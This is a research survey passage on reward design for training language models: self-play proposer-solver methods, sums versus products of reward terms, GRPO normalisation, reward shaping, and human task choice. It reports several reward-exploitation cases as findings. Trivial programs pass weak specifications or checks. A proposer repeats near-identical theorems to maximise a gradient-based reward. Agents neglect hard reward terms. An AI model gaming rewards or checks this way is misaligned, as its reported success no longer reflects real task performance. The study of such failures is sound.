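Majority voting becomes less reliable just as the questions become more useful. With two possible answers and five independent attempts, the majority is right 94% of the time if each attempt is right 80% of the time. At 60% the majority is right 68% of the time, and at 40% only 32%, which is worse than a single attempt. A proposer rewarded for an even split of answers therefore favors the questions on which the vote is least informative. As the questions get harder, the labels become less accurate, and the solver is increasingly rewarded for repeating a common mistake. Voting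 tolerates more errors when a question has many possible answers, because wrong attempts may disagree with each other.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of reinforcing systematic errors. For programming tasks, they replace the vote with five tests that the proposer writes, and the proposer earns its reward if the solver's program passes some but not all of them. However, if one of the tests is wrong, a correct program passes only four, the proposer receives its full reward, and the solver can pass all five only by writing an incorrect program.

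Huang and colleagues report that three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on general reasoning benchmarks by 3.81 points, despite imperfect labels. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the same loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty tasks, some written by humans and some by the proposer.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* is the best test of how much reliable checking helps. The solver writes Rust programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs. Verus may reject a correct program but never accepts one that breaks the specification. It checks only what the specification requires, so if that is just a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The proposer gets no reward. Its prompt contains earlier problems, with labels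 such as "easy" or "hard" based on the solver's pass rates, and a request for a new problem at a given level.

| Version | Translated problems | MBPP | HumanEval | Average change over nine measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% | – |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% | −5.6% |
| Same examples every round | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% | −10.6% |
| No check of solutions | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% | −35.6% |

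The middle columns give the share of single attempts that succeeded on three sets of programming problems, averaged over five runs. Training on every solution, right or wrong, halved these success rates. Removing the difficulty labels lowered them far less, and also less than removing variety did.

The proposer had poor control over difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that difficulty hardly matters. Wilf and colleagues defined hard problems as those with a pass rate below 20%, but the problems meant to be hard had an average pass rate of 36%, and those meant to be easy averaged 55%. The comparison measures the value of a vague request for difficulty, and a proposer that could control difficulty more precisely might gain more.

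### How much the proposer's training adds

Self-play can produce large gains without any human-written tasks. Zhao and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. But this doesn't show that the proposer's reward caused the gain, since a solver may improve by training on any reasonable tasks. Four projects tested the effect of training the proposer by comparing against a setup in which the solver trains as usual and the proposer receives no training of its own.

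| Project and test | Before | Only the solver trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Questioning, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning, linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |
| CompassPlay's test of Absolute Zero's rule, coding | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| CompassPlay's test of Absolute Zero's rule, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
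| Search Self-play, seven question sets | 41.5 | 44.2 | 49.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues, six planning benchmarks | 56.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 |

In five of the seven rows, more than 70% of the improvement came without rewarding the proposer. In the mathematics row, Absolute Zero's reward added nothing.

In *Search Self-play*, the untrained proposer stayed frozen, and the solver soon answered about 90% of its questions correctly and began to overfit. In the other projects, the proposer and solver share one network, so training the solver also changes the proposer. Jiang and colleagues found that the proposer wrote correct problems more often when they trained only the solver. An "untrained" proposer of this kind is therefore a strong baseline, and the small gains over it are weak evidence of what happens with two separate models.

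The other exception, programming in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, comes from a test of 123 problems, where the difference of 4.8 points is about six problems. Chen and colleagues also report the best test score each run reached during training, which inflates every version's score. When they updated the proposer every ten steps instead of every five, the programming score fell to 32.4, below the result with no updates, so the difference looks a lot like noise.

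Direct comparisons between formulas are rarer still. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* found that a reward that peaks at 50% slightly lowered accuracy, as the opening section described. Jiang and colleagues compared their structural reward with one that preferred tasks solved 25% to 75% of the time. The structural reward did better on all six benchmarks, and the widest gap was 58.6% to 29.7%. But the version with the 25% to 75% reward also used a different training algorithm, which learned from pairs of good and bad proposals the researchers had collected beforehand, so the result can't be credited to the reward alone.

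Their test of how to sample the solver's tasks is cleaner. Training the solver on 50% hard problems (solved once or twice in eight attempts), 30% medium and 20% easy beat training it on a mix with half easy problems or one with half medium problems. The hard problems' solve rates, 12.5% to 25%, are just below the 26% that Absolute Zero's rule targets with eight attempts. But the half-medium mix also contained more easy problems than hard ones, so it may have done worse because of the easy ones.

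### Middle difficulty as a stand-in for learning

A solver learns nothing when all its attempts end the same way, which justifies excluding tasks it always fails or always solves. But tasks with success rates nearer to 50% don't necessarily teach more. For example, a program that thoroughly scrambles its input and returns 0 or 1 passes all of Absolute Zero's checks. A solver that can't trace the scrambling will guess and be right half the time. Every reward that peaks at 50% gives this task its highest score, although the solver has nothing to learn from lucky guesses and its learning progress, measured well enough, would be zero.

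Researchers training models for particular skills have run into a milder form of the problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a paper on models that use tools to examine images, calls R-Zero's measure an unreliable proxy. The measure reflects how confused the solver is, and questions that no tool would help answer can also confuse it.

One alternative is to measure learning directly. SOAR, a method that *CompassPlay* describes and re-creates, trains a copy of the solver on each group of proposed problems and rewards the proposer according to how much the copy improves on a reference set. This is the 2017 idea of learning progress, measured on a separate set of problems, and it requires a lot of computation. In the re-creation, each step took 16 short training runs and produced only two to four distinct reward values for 256 problems. After 109 hours of GPU time (computing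 on specialised chips), accuracy was 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below where the model had started. The re-creation departed from the original recipe in five ways and ran only once, so it is better evidence of how much computation the reward requires than of how well SOAR can work.

CompassPlay's own reward estimates the learning without doing the training. A gradient is the direction in which training on a task would push the model's parameters. CompassPlay computes one gradient for the proposed task with a verified solution and another for a set of reference problems that represent the target skill. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

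r = cos(g_task, g_reference)

The reward is 1 if practice on the task would move the solver in exactly the same direction as practice on the reference problems, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and negative if the task would move the solver the wrong way. Tasks that the solver always or never solves still don't earn this reward, so difficulty still rules out some tasks but no longer determines how the rest are ranked.

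With the Absolute Zero set-up otherwise unchanged, this reward gave 58.4% on coding against 56.9% for the difficulty rule, and 50.4% on mathematics against 47.7%, averaged over three runs each. The coding gain is small but fairly consistent, while the mathematics gain is about as large as the variation between CompassPlay's runs. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the proposer's reward used a reference set of 32 mathematics problems with solutions, information the difficulty rule never had. CompassPlay also needs more compute per step. With both methods limited to 69 GPU-hours, it led by about one point on coding and less than one on mathematics, and at 40 GPU-hours the difficulty rule was ahead on both.

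A better measure of learning can also be easier to exploit. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for a solver to prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. With no outside reference set, the reference was the proof of a theorem the proposer had just read. The best way to match the gradient from that proof is to propose the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many of them identical except for the names. Under the difficulty rule, copying had dropped below 1% by round 40, presumably because a solver that has already proved a theorem tends to succeed on a copy of it.

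Multiplying the cosine by a novelty score, which falls to zero for an exact copy, kept copying below 0.5% from round 60 onwards. The solver then proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 under the difficulty rule, using 40% less computation. By round 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty rule, in a single run of each method. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than the difficulty rule.

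## Combining reward terms within a task

Even when an agent has only one task, its reward often has several terms. A walking robot may earn points for speed, balance and low energy use, and a language model may earn them for answering correctly, briefly and in the required format. Whether the designer adds or multiplies these terms affects which parts of the task the agent learns to do well.

Suppose a reward has three terms, each between 0 and 1. If the terms are added, an agent that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 earns 1.8, more than the 1.5 it would earn by scoring 0.5 on each. The agent can therefore neglect the third term if it is hard to improve. If the terms are multiplied, the first set of scores earns 0 and the second earns 0.125.

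A product of reward terms is harder for a beginner to learn from than a sum. If a beginner has a 10% chance of passing each of three independent pass-or-fail checks, it passes at least one in 27% of attempts but all three in only 0.1%. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that every attempt scores zero is 8% with a sum and 99% with a product, so with a product the beginner almost never sees one attempt score higher than another.

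### Sums and products in robot control

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (*How to Train your Quadrotor*, 2020) trained a controller for a racing drone with a reward that multiplied its terms together. The drone's earlier controllers were trained with a reward that added five terms, with weights from 1 to a billion. Of dozens of agents trained that way in simulation, only one could control the real drone.

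The new reward had three terms: how closely the drone turned at the requested rate, how smoothly the motor commands changed, and how close the motors stayed to 34% power, roughly what the drone needs to hover. The reward at each moment was their geometric mean,

r = [(r₁ + ε)(r₂ + ε)(r₃ + ε)]^(1/3)

with each factor capped at 1. The cube root keeps the reward on the same scale as its terms. The small constant ε keeps one zero from wiping out everything else. With ε = 0.01, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 earn 0.20 and scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 earn 0.14, so a beginner can still tell them apart. Raising the neglected term from 0 to 0.1 in the first case more than doubles the reward, to 0.45.

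Every agent trained this way could fly the drone. They drew 5.9 amps on average, compared with 22.9 for the best earlier agent, and training took under an hour instead of nearly nine. However, Mysore and colleagues also changed what the agent could observe and which manoeuvres it practised, so the improvement can't all be attributed to multiplying the reward terms.

Their second experiment is a better test of multiplication. They trained agents on four simulated tasks with the reward terms either added or multiplied, using three standard learning algorithms (DDPG, PPO and SAC). The table shows the agents' scores on the summed reward and the spread between runs.

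| Task | DDPG, sum | DDPG, product | PPO, sum | PPO, product | SAC, sum | SAC, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 2273 ± 195 | 1659 ± 161 | 1875 ± 374 | 1435 ± 220 | 949 ± 482 | 1260 ± 186 |
| Ant | 1687 ± 285 | 1543 ± 37 | 362 ± 606 | 198 ± 31 | 1300 ± 226 | −138 ± 39 |
| Acrobot | 463 ± 65 | 649 ± 97 | 462 ± 53 | 514 ± 44 | 513 ± 47 | 736 ± 20 |
| Pendulum | 298 ± 26 | 349 ± 12 | 287 ± 19 | 312 ± 2 | 416 ± 6 | 405 ± 7 |

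Even when tested on the sum of the reward terms, agents trained on the product scored higher than agents trained on the sum in 6 of 12 comparisons. When tested on the product, they scored higher in 9 of 12. Their results also varied less between runs in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

Steadier results were not always better. On Ant, a four-legged walker, SAC agents trained on the product of the reward terms failed consistently. They also failed when trained on the rescaled progress term alone, so multiplication was probably not the main cause. On Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, DDPG and PPO agents trained on the sum scored higher because they ran faster, but they used more energy and overextended their joints. Whether that is better depends on how much the designer cares about joint overextension.

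The sums on most tasks also had hand-tuned weights, while the products had none. Only Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing upright, used identical terms for both rules. Agents trained with the product scored higher on Acrobot with all three algorithms on both tests, which is the clearest evidence in the study for multiplication.

A designer can also choose a rule between a sum and a product, or one stricter than a product. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, use the power mean of n terms:

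M = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lowering p makes a weak term count for more. The table shows how low the weaker of two terms can be when they combine to 0.5.

| p | Type of mean | Lowest possible weaker term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 0 |
| 0 (limit) | Geometric | 0.25 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.33 |
| −∞ (limit) | Minimum | 0.50 |

El Mabsout and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its usual reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Without the power mean, agents often stood still and collected about 1,000 points. After 48,000 steps, agents trained with the power mean averaged 2,289 on the usual reward, and those without it averaged 750. That is a short training run, and the researchers concede that their method's final performance is lower than that of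 other methods when training continues.

The drone's reward combines its terms at each moment, so rewards still add up over time and standard algorithms work unchanged. El Mabsout and colleagues instead combine estimates of each term's long-run total. This lets an agent neglect one term briefly if that leads to a better result later, but it requires a modified algorithm.

Multiplying reward terms can also teach a robot to do the parts of a task in order. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) multiplies a term for the position of the robot's base by a term for the pose of its arm. Suppose the base is far from its target, so its term is 0.1, while the arm's term is 0.5. Improving the arm's term by 0.2 adds 0.02 to the reward, while improving the base's term by the same amount adds 0.1. Once the robot is close enough, the base's term stops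 rising, and only the arm can add more. The robot learned to move into position and then reach, without a programmed switch between the two.

The lunar robot's designers also had to keep every reward term at zero or above, because breaking a safety limit multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. If a term for wasted power were −2, a factor of 0.5 would turn it into −1, so breaking the limit would reduce the penalty for wasting power.

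### Right answers and short answers

Language models often reason at great length, so trainers reward brevity as well as correctness. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They compare this sum with a success gate, which rewards brevity only if the answer is right.

| Answer | Sum | Gate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
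| Right and short | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right but long | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time if it reasons at length and 20% of the time if it keeps within the limit. Under the sum, a long attempt earns 0.6 on average and a short one earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. Under the gate, the long attempt still earns 0.6, but the short one earns only 0.4. On an easy problem, with success rates of 95% and 90%, the short attempt earns more under both rules. The gate therefore encourages brevity mainly where it lowers accuracy only slightly, while the sum encourages it everywhere.

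More generally, if the point for brevity has weight w, the sum favours a short attempt unless reasoning at length raises the chance of success by more than w. Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 therefore changes the best choice only on problems where long reasoning adds at least 50 percentage points. This may be why reweighting had little effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a point under the usual training method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

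That usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several answers to the same prompt and turns each answer's reward R into an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

GRPO loses information when a reward has several terms. Suppose a reward has two terms worth one point each. If one of two answers earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earned one point or two. GDPO, Liu and colleagues' alternative, calculates an advantage for each term separately and then adds them. The table shows their AIME results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

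| Reward and method | Right answers | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With either method, the sum made nearly all answers short but lowered accuracy. Answers were somewhat less brief with the gate, but accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than with the sum. Only the gate with GDPO left the model more accurate than it had been before.

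A gate needs a clear line between right and wrong, which a graded reward lacks. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

R × 1 / (1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄)

Here ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. If α were 1, an answer of average length would keep half its reward, and an answer twice as long would keep a third. A wrong answer gets zero reward at any length, so the model can't gain reward just by being brief. When Li and colleagues added a length term to the reward instead of multiplying by one, answers quickly became shorter and the task reward fell at every weight they tried. The model trained with multiplication scored 44.0 on AIME using 8,760 tokens on average, while the model trained with no length term scored 41.0 using 12,885.

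Comparing lengths within the group also accounts for a prompt's difficulty. Answers to a prompt that needs long reasoning have a high average length, so a long answer to it loses no more reward than a short answer to an easy prompt. A fixed limit of 4,000 tokens does not adjust for difficulty, and it lowered the AIME score to 32.5.

Small weights might seem to make the choice of rule unimportant, and one careful comparison supports that. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Self-Harmony* (2025), a model rewrites a maths question and answers its own version. The reward is 1 for the target answer, with penalties for format errors and for rewrites that fail to give a useful second view. Wang and colleagues compared two versions with the same penalty weights,

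(1 − w₁P₁)(1 − w₂P₂) × correct

correct − w₁P₁ − w₂P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the penalties. On mid-level problems, the product learned slightly faster at first, but both versions ended at a similar level. With weights of 0.1, which the researchers used in most cases, a right answer with both penalties in full earns 0.81 under the product and 0.80 under the sum. A wrong answer earns 0 under the product and at worst −0.2 under the sum. Neither version gives the model a reason to sacrifice the right answer, so similar results are what one would expect.

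But a small weight is not always safe under GRPO. Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method that penalises length only on right answers. With a weight of just 0.01, it cut the average answer on MATH500, an easier set of problems, from 5,788 tokens to 1,349, and the score fell from 87.2 to 76.0. A weight twenty times larger cut the length only slightly more, to 1,265 tokens, but lowered the score to 60.5. A likely reason is that when every answer in a group is right, only the length term differs, and dividing by σ scales up that difference however small the weight is. Multiplication doesn't remove this effect, so Li and colleagues also choose an α at which the length factor rarely turns a good answer's advantage negative.

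Other recent comparisons mostly favour products and gates. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), which trains a model to control a smart home, replacing a product with a sum lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a tool-using model did better with a gate that adapted during training than with a plain sum, but a gate with a fixed weight did worst of all the reward structures tested.

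Designers who multiply reward terms often take steps to avoid zeros. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards the quality of a model's reasoning, limits each penalty so that its factor never reaches zero, much as a fall in figure skating leaves half of the jump's base value. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025) allow zeros in *SAIL-RL*, whose main term multiplies scores for deciding whether a question needs reasoning, for the reasoning itself and for the answer. But they first train the model on 400,000 worked examples, so it already has some skill when this reward applies, and they remove problems that are trivial or unsolvable.

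### Reward shaping

Another way to help a beginner is to add rewards for progress towards the goal. This technique, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so the agent learned to ride in circles near the start. If each metre closer earns 1 point, a loop that goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points every time, even if the agent never reaches the goal.

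Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. It also has a converse: for any bonus that can't be written this way, there is some task in which adding it makes the agent's best policy worse under the original reward.

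The proof sums the bonuses along a path. With γ = 1, they are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, so everything cancels except the last potential minus the first. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does in between. A cyclist that rides in a loop gains 10 points on the way out and loses 10 on the way back.

A bonus for attempting something hard fails this test. Suppose the earlier two tasks, with difficulties of 0.2 and 0.7, each carry a bonus of twice the difficulty for any attempt. If the agent completes the easy task 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, the bonus makes it switch to the hard task, which has an expected reward of 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5, compared with 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for the easy one. To write the bonus as a potential, the designer would have to give the state "working on the hard task" a potential of 1.4.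 The agent would lose those 1.4 points when the task ended, whether it passed or failed. The easy task's bonus would cancel in the same way, so the expected rewards would again be 0.8 for the easy task and 0.1 for the hard one.

A designer can't use potential-based shaping to get the agent to choose harder tasks, because the theorem guarantees that the best choice stays the same. Shaping is useful within a task the agent has already chosen. For example, a coding agent could earn points as more tests pass and lose them if its next edit makes those tests fail. This gives an agent early in training feedback before it can pass every test, without making a half-finished program worth more than a finished one.

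The theorem describes the best possible policy, so an agent with limited training may still learn different things with and without shaping. Shaping has no effect if GRPO gives each answer a single total reward. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 the bonuses add the same −Φ(s₀) to every total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bonuses could help only if the trainer credited individual steps.

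### Weighting a fixed set of tasks

Even if a trainer gives every prompt in a fixed list the same weight, the model learns most from those it solves about half the time, for the reasons given in the opening section. Under GRPO, how much more it learns from them depends on whether the advantages are divided by σ. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers, with and without that division. A group's pull is the sum of the absolute values of its advantages.

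| Right answers out of 8 | One right answer, GRPO | Pull of the group, GRPO | One right answer, no division | Pull of the group, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 5.3 | +0.88 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 6.9 | +0.75 | 3.0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 8.0 | +0.50 | 4.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 5.3 | +0.13 | 1.75 |
| 0 or 8 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Without division by σ, a prompt with one correct response has 44% as much influence on learning as a prompt with half its responses correct. Dividing by σ raises this to 66%, which shifts learning towards prompts that are very hard or very easy for the model.

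Without the division, training maximises the average solve rate p across prompts, whereas with the division and large groups, it maximises the average of arcsin(√p). Under the second objective, raising a hard prompt's solve rate from 5% to 10% is worth about as much as raising another prompt's from 50% to 60%, or an easy prompt's from 90% to 95%.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removed the division by σ. Liu and colleagues say that its designers wanted to reduce this difficulty bias, and that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same change. Dr. GRPO better suits a trainer who wants the most tasks solved on average, but one who cares most about rare successes on hard prompts has a reason to keep the division.

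Removing the division can cause trouble when there are several reward terms. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format. Without the division none did, though average accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. This may be because the two rewards differ in scale. When the answers in a group are equally correct, GRPO scales up the remaining difference in format, but without the division the format reward stays small compared with a correctness reward that varies by up to 6 points. This result is weak evidence about training on a single pass-or-fail reward.

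*CPGD* (2025) compared several weightings on maths benchmarks and found that using raw rewards, without subtracting the group's mean, made performance much worse. Subtracting the mean doesn't change which prompts matter on average, but it makes the training signal less noisy, which is a reason to keep that step when adjusting for difficulty. Filtering out trivial and unsolvable problems, as Shu and colleagues do, is the simplest form of difficulty weighting, because it gives those problems a weight of zero.

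A trainer can't emphasise hard prompts in GRPO by multiplying their rewards or by adding the same bonus to every attempt. If every reward for a prompt triples, μ and σ triple too, so the advantages stay the same. A bonus for every attempt raises μ by the same amount, so it cancels out. The trainer has to multiply the advantages after GRPO has calculated them. Without the division by σ, multiplying the rewards does work, but the bonus still cancels out.

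GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so these weightings change which tasks an agent gets better at but don't teach it to select harder ones. Training affects selection when the choice is part of the answer, for example if a prompt lists three bugs and asks the model to fix one. Attempts in the same group then differ in difficulty, and the combination rule determines which choice gets the higher advantage.

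Difficulty weighting can still affect later choices indirectly by changing the success curve. If extra training on hard prompts makes an agent more skilled, a reward of difficulty times execution will lead it to pick harder tasks than before.

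## What people and language models choose when the choice is theirs

People and language models often don't pick the task with the highest expected reward. They may misjudge their chance of success, or they may be pursuing something the reward leaves out, such as a medal or the satisfaction of doing something hard. An experimenter can separate these explanations by asking the agent to estimate its chances, or by offering gambles with known odds. If the choice would maximize expected reward under the agent's wrong estimate, that error explains the choice. If the agent knows the odds and still passes up the higher expected reward, it has some other aim.

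### The appeal of an even chance

Some people choose hard tasks without being paid to. *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior* (Atkinson, 1957) proposed a formula for this, in which P is a person's own estimate of their chance of success. Success brings more pride on a task that seems harder, so Atkinson set its value at 1 − P. The expected pride is then P(1 − P), which is highest at an even chance of success, as the learnability score for training tasks is.

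Failure brings embarrassment, and more of it on an easy task, so Atkinson set its cost at P. Since failure happens with probability 1 − P, the expected embarrassment is also P(1 − P). The total pull of a task is therefore

(M_s − M_f) × P(1 − P)

where M_s is how strongly the person wants to succeed and M_f how strongly they fear failure. Someone who mainly wants to succeed likes an even chance best. Someone who mainly fears failure likes it least and, if they have to take part, will pick something very easy or almost impossible.

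Atkinson cites a test by the psychologist David McClelland, in which five-year-olds threw rings at a peg from a distance they chose. Children who scored high on a non-verbal measure of the desire to achieve threw more often from a moderate distance. The others more often stood right next to the peg or so far away that they had almost no chance.

The achievement-minded children, though, succeeded about 33% of the time from their favourite distance, not 50%. Atkinson suggested that a strong desire to succeed makes people overestimate their chances, so that a one-in-three chance feels like an even one. The children could also have chosen that distance with accurate estimates if pride grew with the square of difficulty, because the pull would then be P(1 − P)², which peaks at one in three. Asking the children to predict their hits before they threw would have helped to decide between these explanations.

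In a gambling experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, participants chose between bets with the same expected value, such as a certain 30 cents or one chance in six of $1.80. Those with a strong desire to achieve were more likely to prefer two to four chances in six. The experimenters stated the odds, and skill didn't affect the outcome, so a taste for moderate risk explains this preference better than a misjudged chance of winning. But because all the bets had the same expected value, the choices don't show how much money anyone would give up to take a moderate risk.

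### What grades and pay add

Suppose a person also earns a fixed amount v for each success, however hard the task. If m stands for M_s − M_f and is positive, the total pull becomes mP(1 − P) + vP, which peaks at

P = (1 + v/m)/2

A reward half as strong as the person's own drive raises their preferred chance of success from 50% to 75%. Once the reward is as strong as the drive, the person prefers a task they are certain to complete.

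Susan Harter's 1978 experiment with children fits this extension of Atkinson's model. The children could choose anagrams of different lengths, and they chose easier ones when they expected grades. If a grade counts right answers and ignores their difficulty, choosing easier anagrams is a sensible response to it. According to Butler and Nisan (1986), expecting a grade affected the children's motivation much as other outside rewards did in other studies.

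Telling children to aim for a result may not be enough to make them choose easier tasks. In *The Effect of Level of Task Difficulty on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, fifth and sixth graders used an educational program after hearing instructions that stressed either reaching a set goal or the process of solving problems. Contrary to the researcher's hypothesis, the goal instructions did not lead children to choose an easier level.

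A reward that rises with difficulty should affect choices differently from a grade. If success earns v(1 − P), the total pull of a task is (m + v) × P(1 − P). People who want to succeed still prefer an even chance, only more strongly. For people who mainly fear failure, m is negative and an even chance is normally the worst option, but a large enough v makes m + v positive and an even chance the best option. In this model, multiplying difficulty by success can therefore draw these people towards moderate tasks, while a flat reward for each success draws them to the easiest. Atkinson's experiments don't test this prediction.

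### Overreaching for a larger payment

*Choosing Complexity* is a more recent test with real money. In each of two rounds, 307 students chose between an easier and a harder rule for typing 20 letters. Another 103 students were assigned all four tasks in pilot sessions, so their success rates roughly show what each task was worth to an average student.

| Task | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Pilot success rate | Expected pay |
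|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, easier | $5.00 | $1.00 | 98.1% | $4.92 |
| Pair 1, harder | $9.00 | $1.00 | 51.5% | $5.12 |
| Pair 2, easier | $6.50 | $1.00 | 75.7% | $5.16 |
| Pair 2, harder | $11.00 | $1.00 | 43.2% | $5.32 |

For the average student, the two tasks in each pair were worth almost the same, so the best choice depended on individual skill. Students chose the harder task 51% of the time. The researchers estimated each student's chances of success and concluded that about 75% of choices maximised expected pay. In the remaining quarter, the students all chose the harder task when the easier one had higher expected pay.

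It is more certain that students chose tasks that were too hard than that they never chose tasks that were too easy. The researchers' statistical model infers a student's hidden skill partly from the student's choices. If a student picks easy tasks, the model lowers its estimate of how well that student would have done on the hard ones, which makes the cautious choice look right. The model likewise raises its estimate for students who picked hard tasks, which makes those choices look better, yet many of them still came out as mistakes.

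The students also seem to have earned little extra by being free to choose. They averaged $5.13 on the first pair and $5.24 on the second. If everyone had done the harder task and succeeded at the pilot rates, the averages would have been $5.12 and $5.32. The pilot sample was small, and these last two figures could easily be off by 40 or 50 cents, so choice may have helped somewhat.

Before the typing tasks, students solved 11 pattern puzzles and guessed how many they had got right. Overconfidence was the guess minus the score. Each extra right answer raised the probability of choosing the harder task by about 3 percentage points. When the researchers included overconfidence in the analysis, each extra right answer added 5.0 percentage points and each extra point of overconfidence added 5.3. Together, these figures imply that students who guessed higher were more likely to choose the harder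 task, but that among students with the same guess, a higher score made almost no difference.

The evidence that overconfidence caused the overreaching is mixed. Among students with the same score, those who guessed higher also had better estimated chances on the typing tasks and earned more on the second pair, so their guesses apparently reflected something about their ability that the 11 puzzles didn't measure. Students also underestimated their puzzle scores about as often as they overestimated them, so misjudging their ability wouldn't easily explain why all their errors in task choice went one way.

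The students may have misjudged their chances on these particular tasks, or they may have enjoyed the harder rule or the gamble. The researchers asked them to estimate their puzzle scores but not their chances on each typing task, so the experiment can't distinguish misjudgment from another aim.

### Medals, injuries and training

Elite athletes know their success rates far better than students with five practice tasks do, but they have more reasons not to maximize their expected score. One reason is that medals depend on rank, as in the gymnastics finals. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘choke factor’* (2017) describes such contests as tournaments, in which rewards are fixed in advance, concentrated at the top and based on relative performance.

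A weightlifter's rank can change which lift is the best to attempt. Suppose a lifter with one attempt left has an 80% chance of adding 1 kg to their best lift, and the chance drops by 10 percentage points with each further kilogram. The largest average gain is 2 kg, which the lifter gets by trying to add either 4 kg (a 50% chance) or 5 kg (a 40% chance). But if the lifter needs 7 kg for a medal, they should try for 7, even though the chance is 20% and the average gain is only 1.4 kg. A leader who needs only 1 kg more to secure the win should take the 80% lift.

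A missed last attempt leaves a weightlifter's best weight intact, so the lifter risks only the possible improvement. Frequent failures late in a competition therefore aren't necessarily a sign of recklessness. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers Olympic Games and world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. In the snatch, lifters succeeded on 73% of first attempts, 57% of second attempts and 40% of third attempts. In the clean and jerk, the rates were 81%, 56% and 32%.

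Genakos and Pagliero then compared the weights that the same lifter attempted at different ranks. Lifters took more risk as their rank fell from first to sixth, then gradually less, and from about 17th place down they took no more than leaders. A lifter in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than when in first, about half the average increase from one attempt to the next. This estimate accounts for the effect of earlier attempts on both rank and the next weight. A simpler comparison within each competition gave 0.9 kg, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

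The pattern fits the value lifters place on medals. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place (0.4 kg) and between third and fourth (0.2 kg), where the lower-ranked lifter just misses a title or a medal. Lifters far down the ranking have less reason to try a bold lift, because even that is unlikely to win them a medal.

Pressure may explain part of the leaders' caution. At a given weight, lifters in sixth place were at least 10% more likely to succeed than lifters in first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that leaders choke under pressure, since they have every reason to try hard. A leader who expects to choke has a lower chance of success at each weight, and so should choose a lighter one even if the aim is to maximise kilograms.

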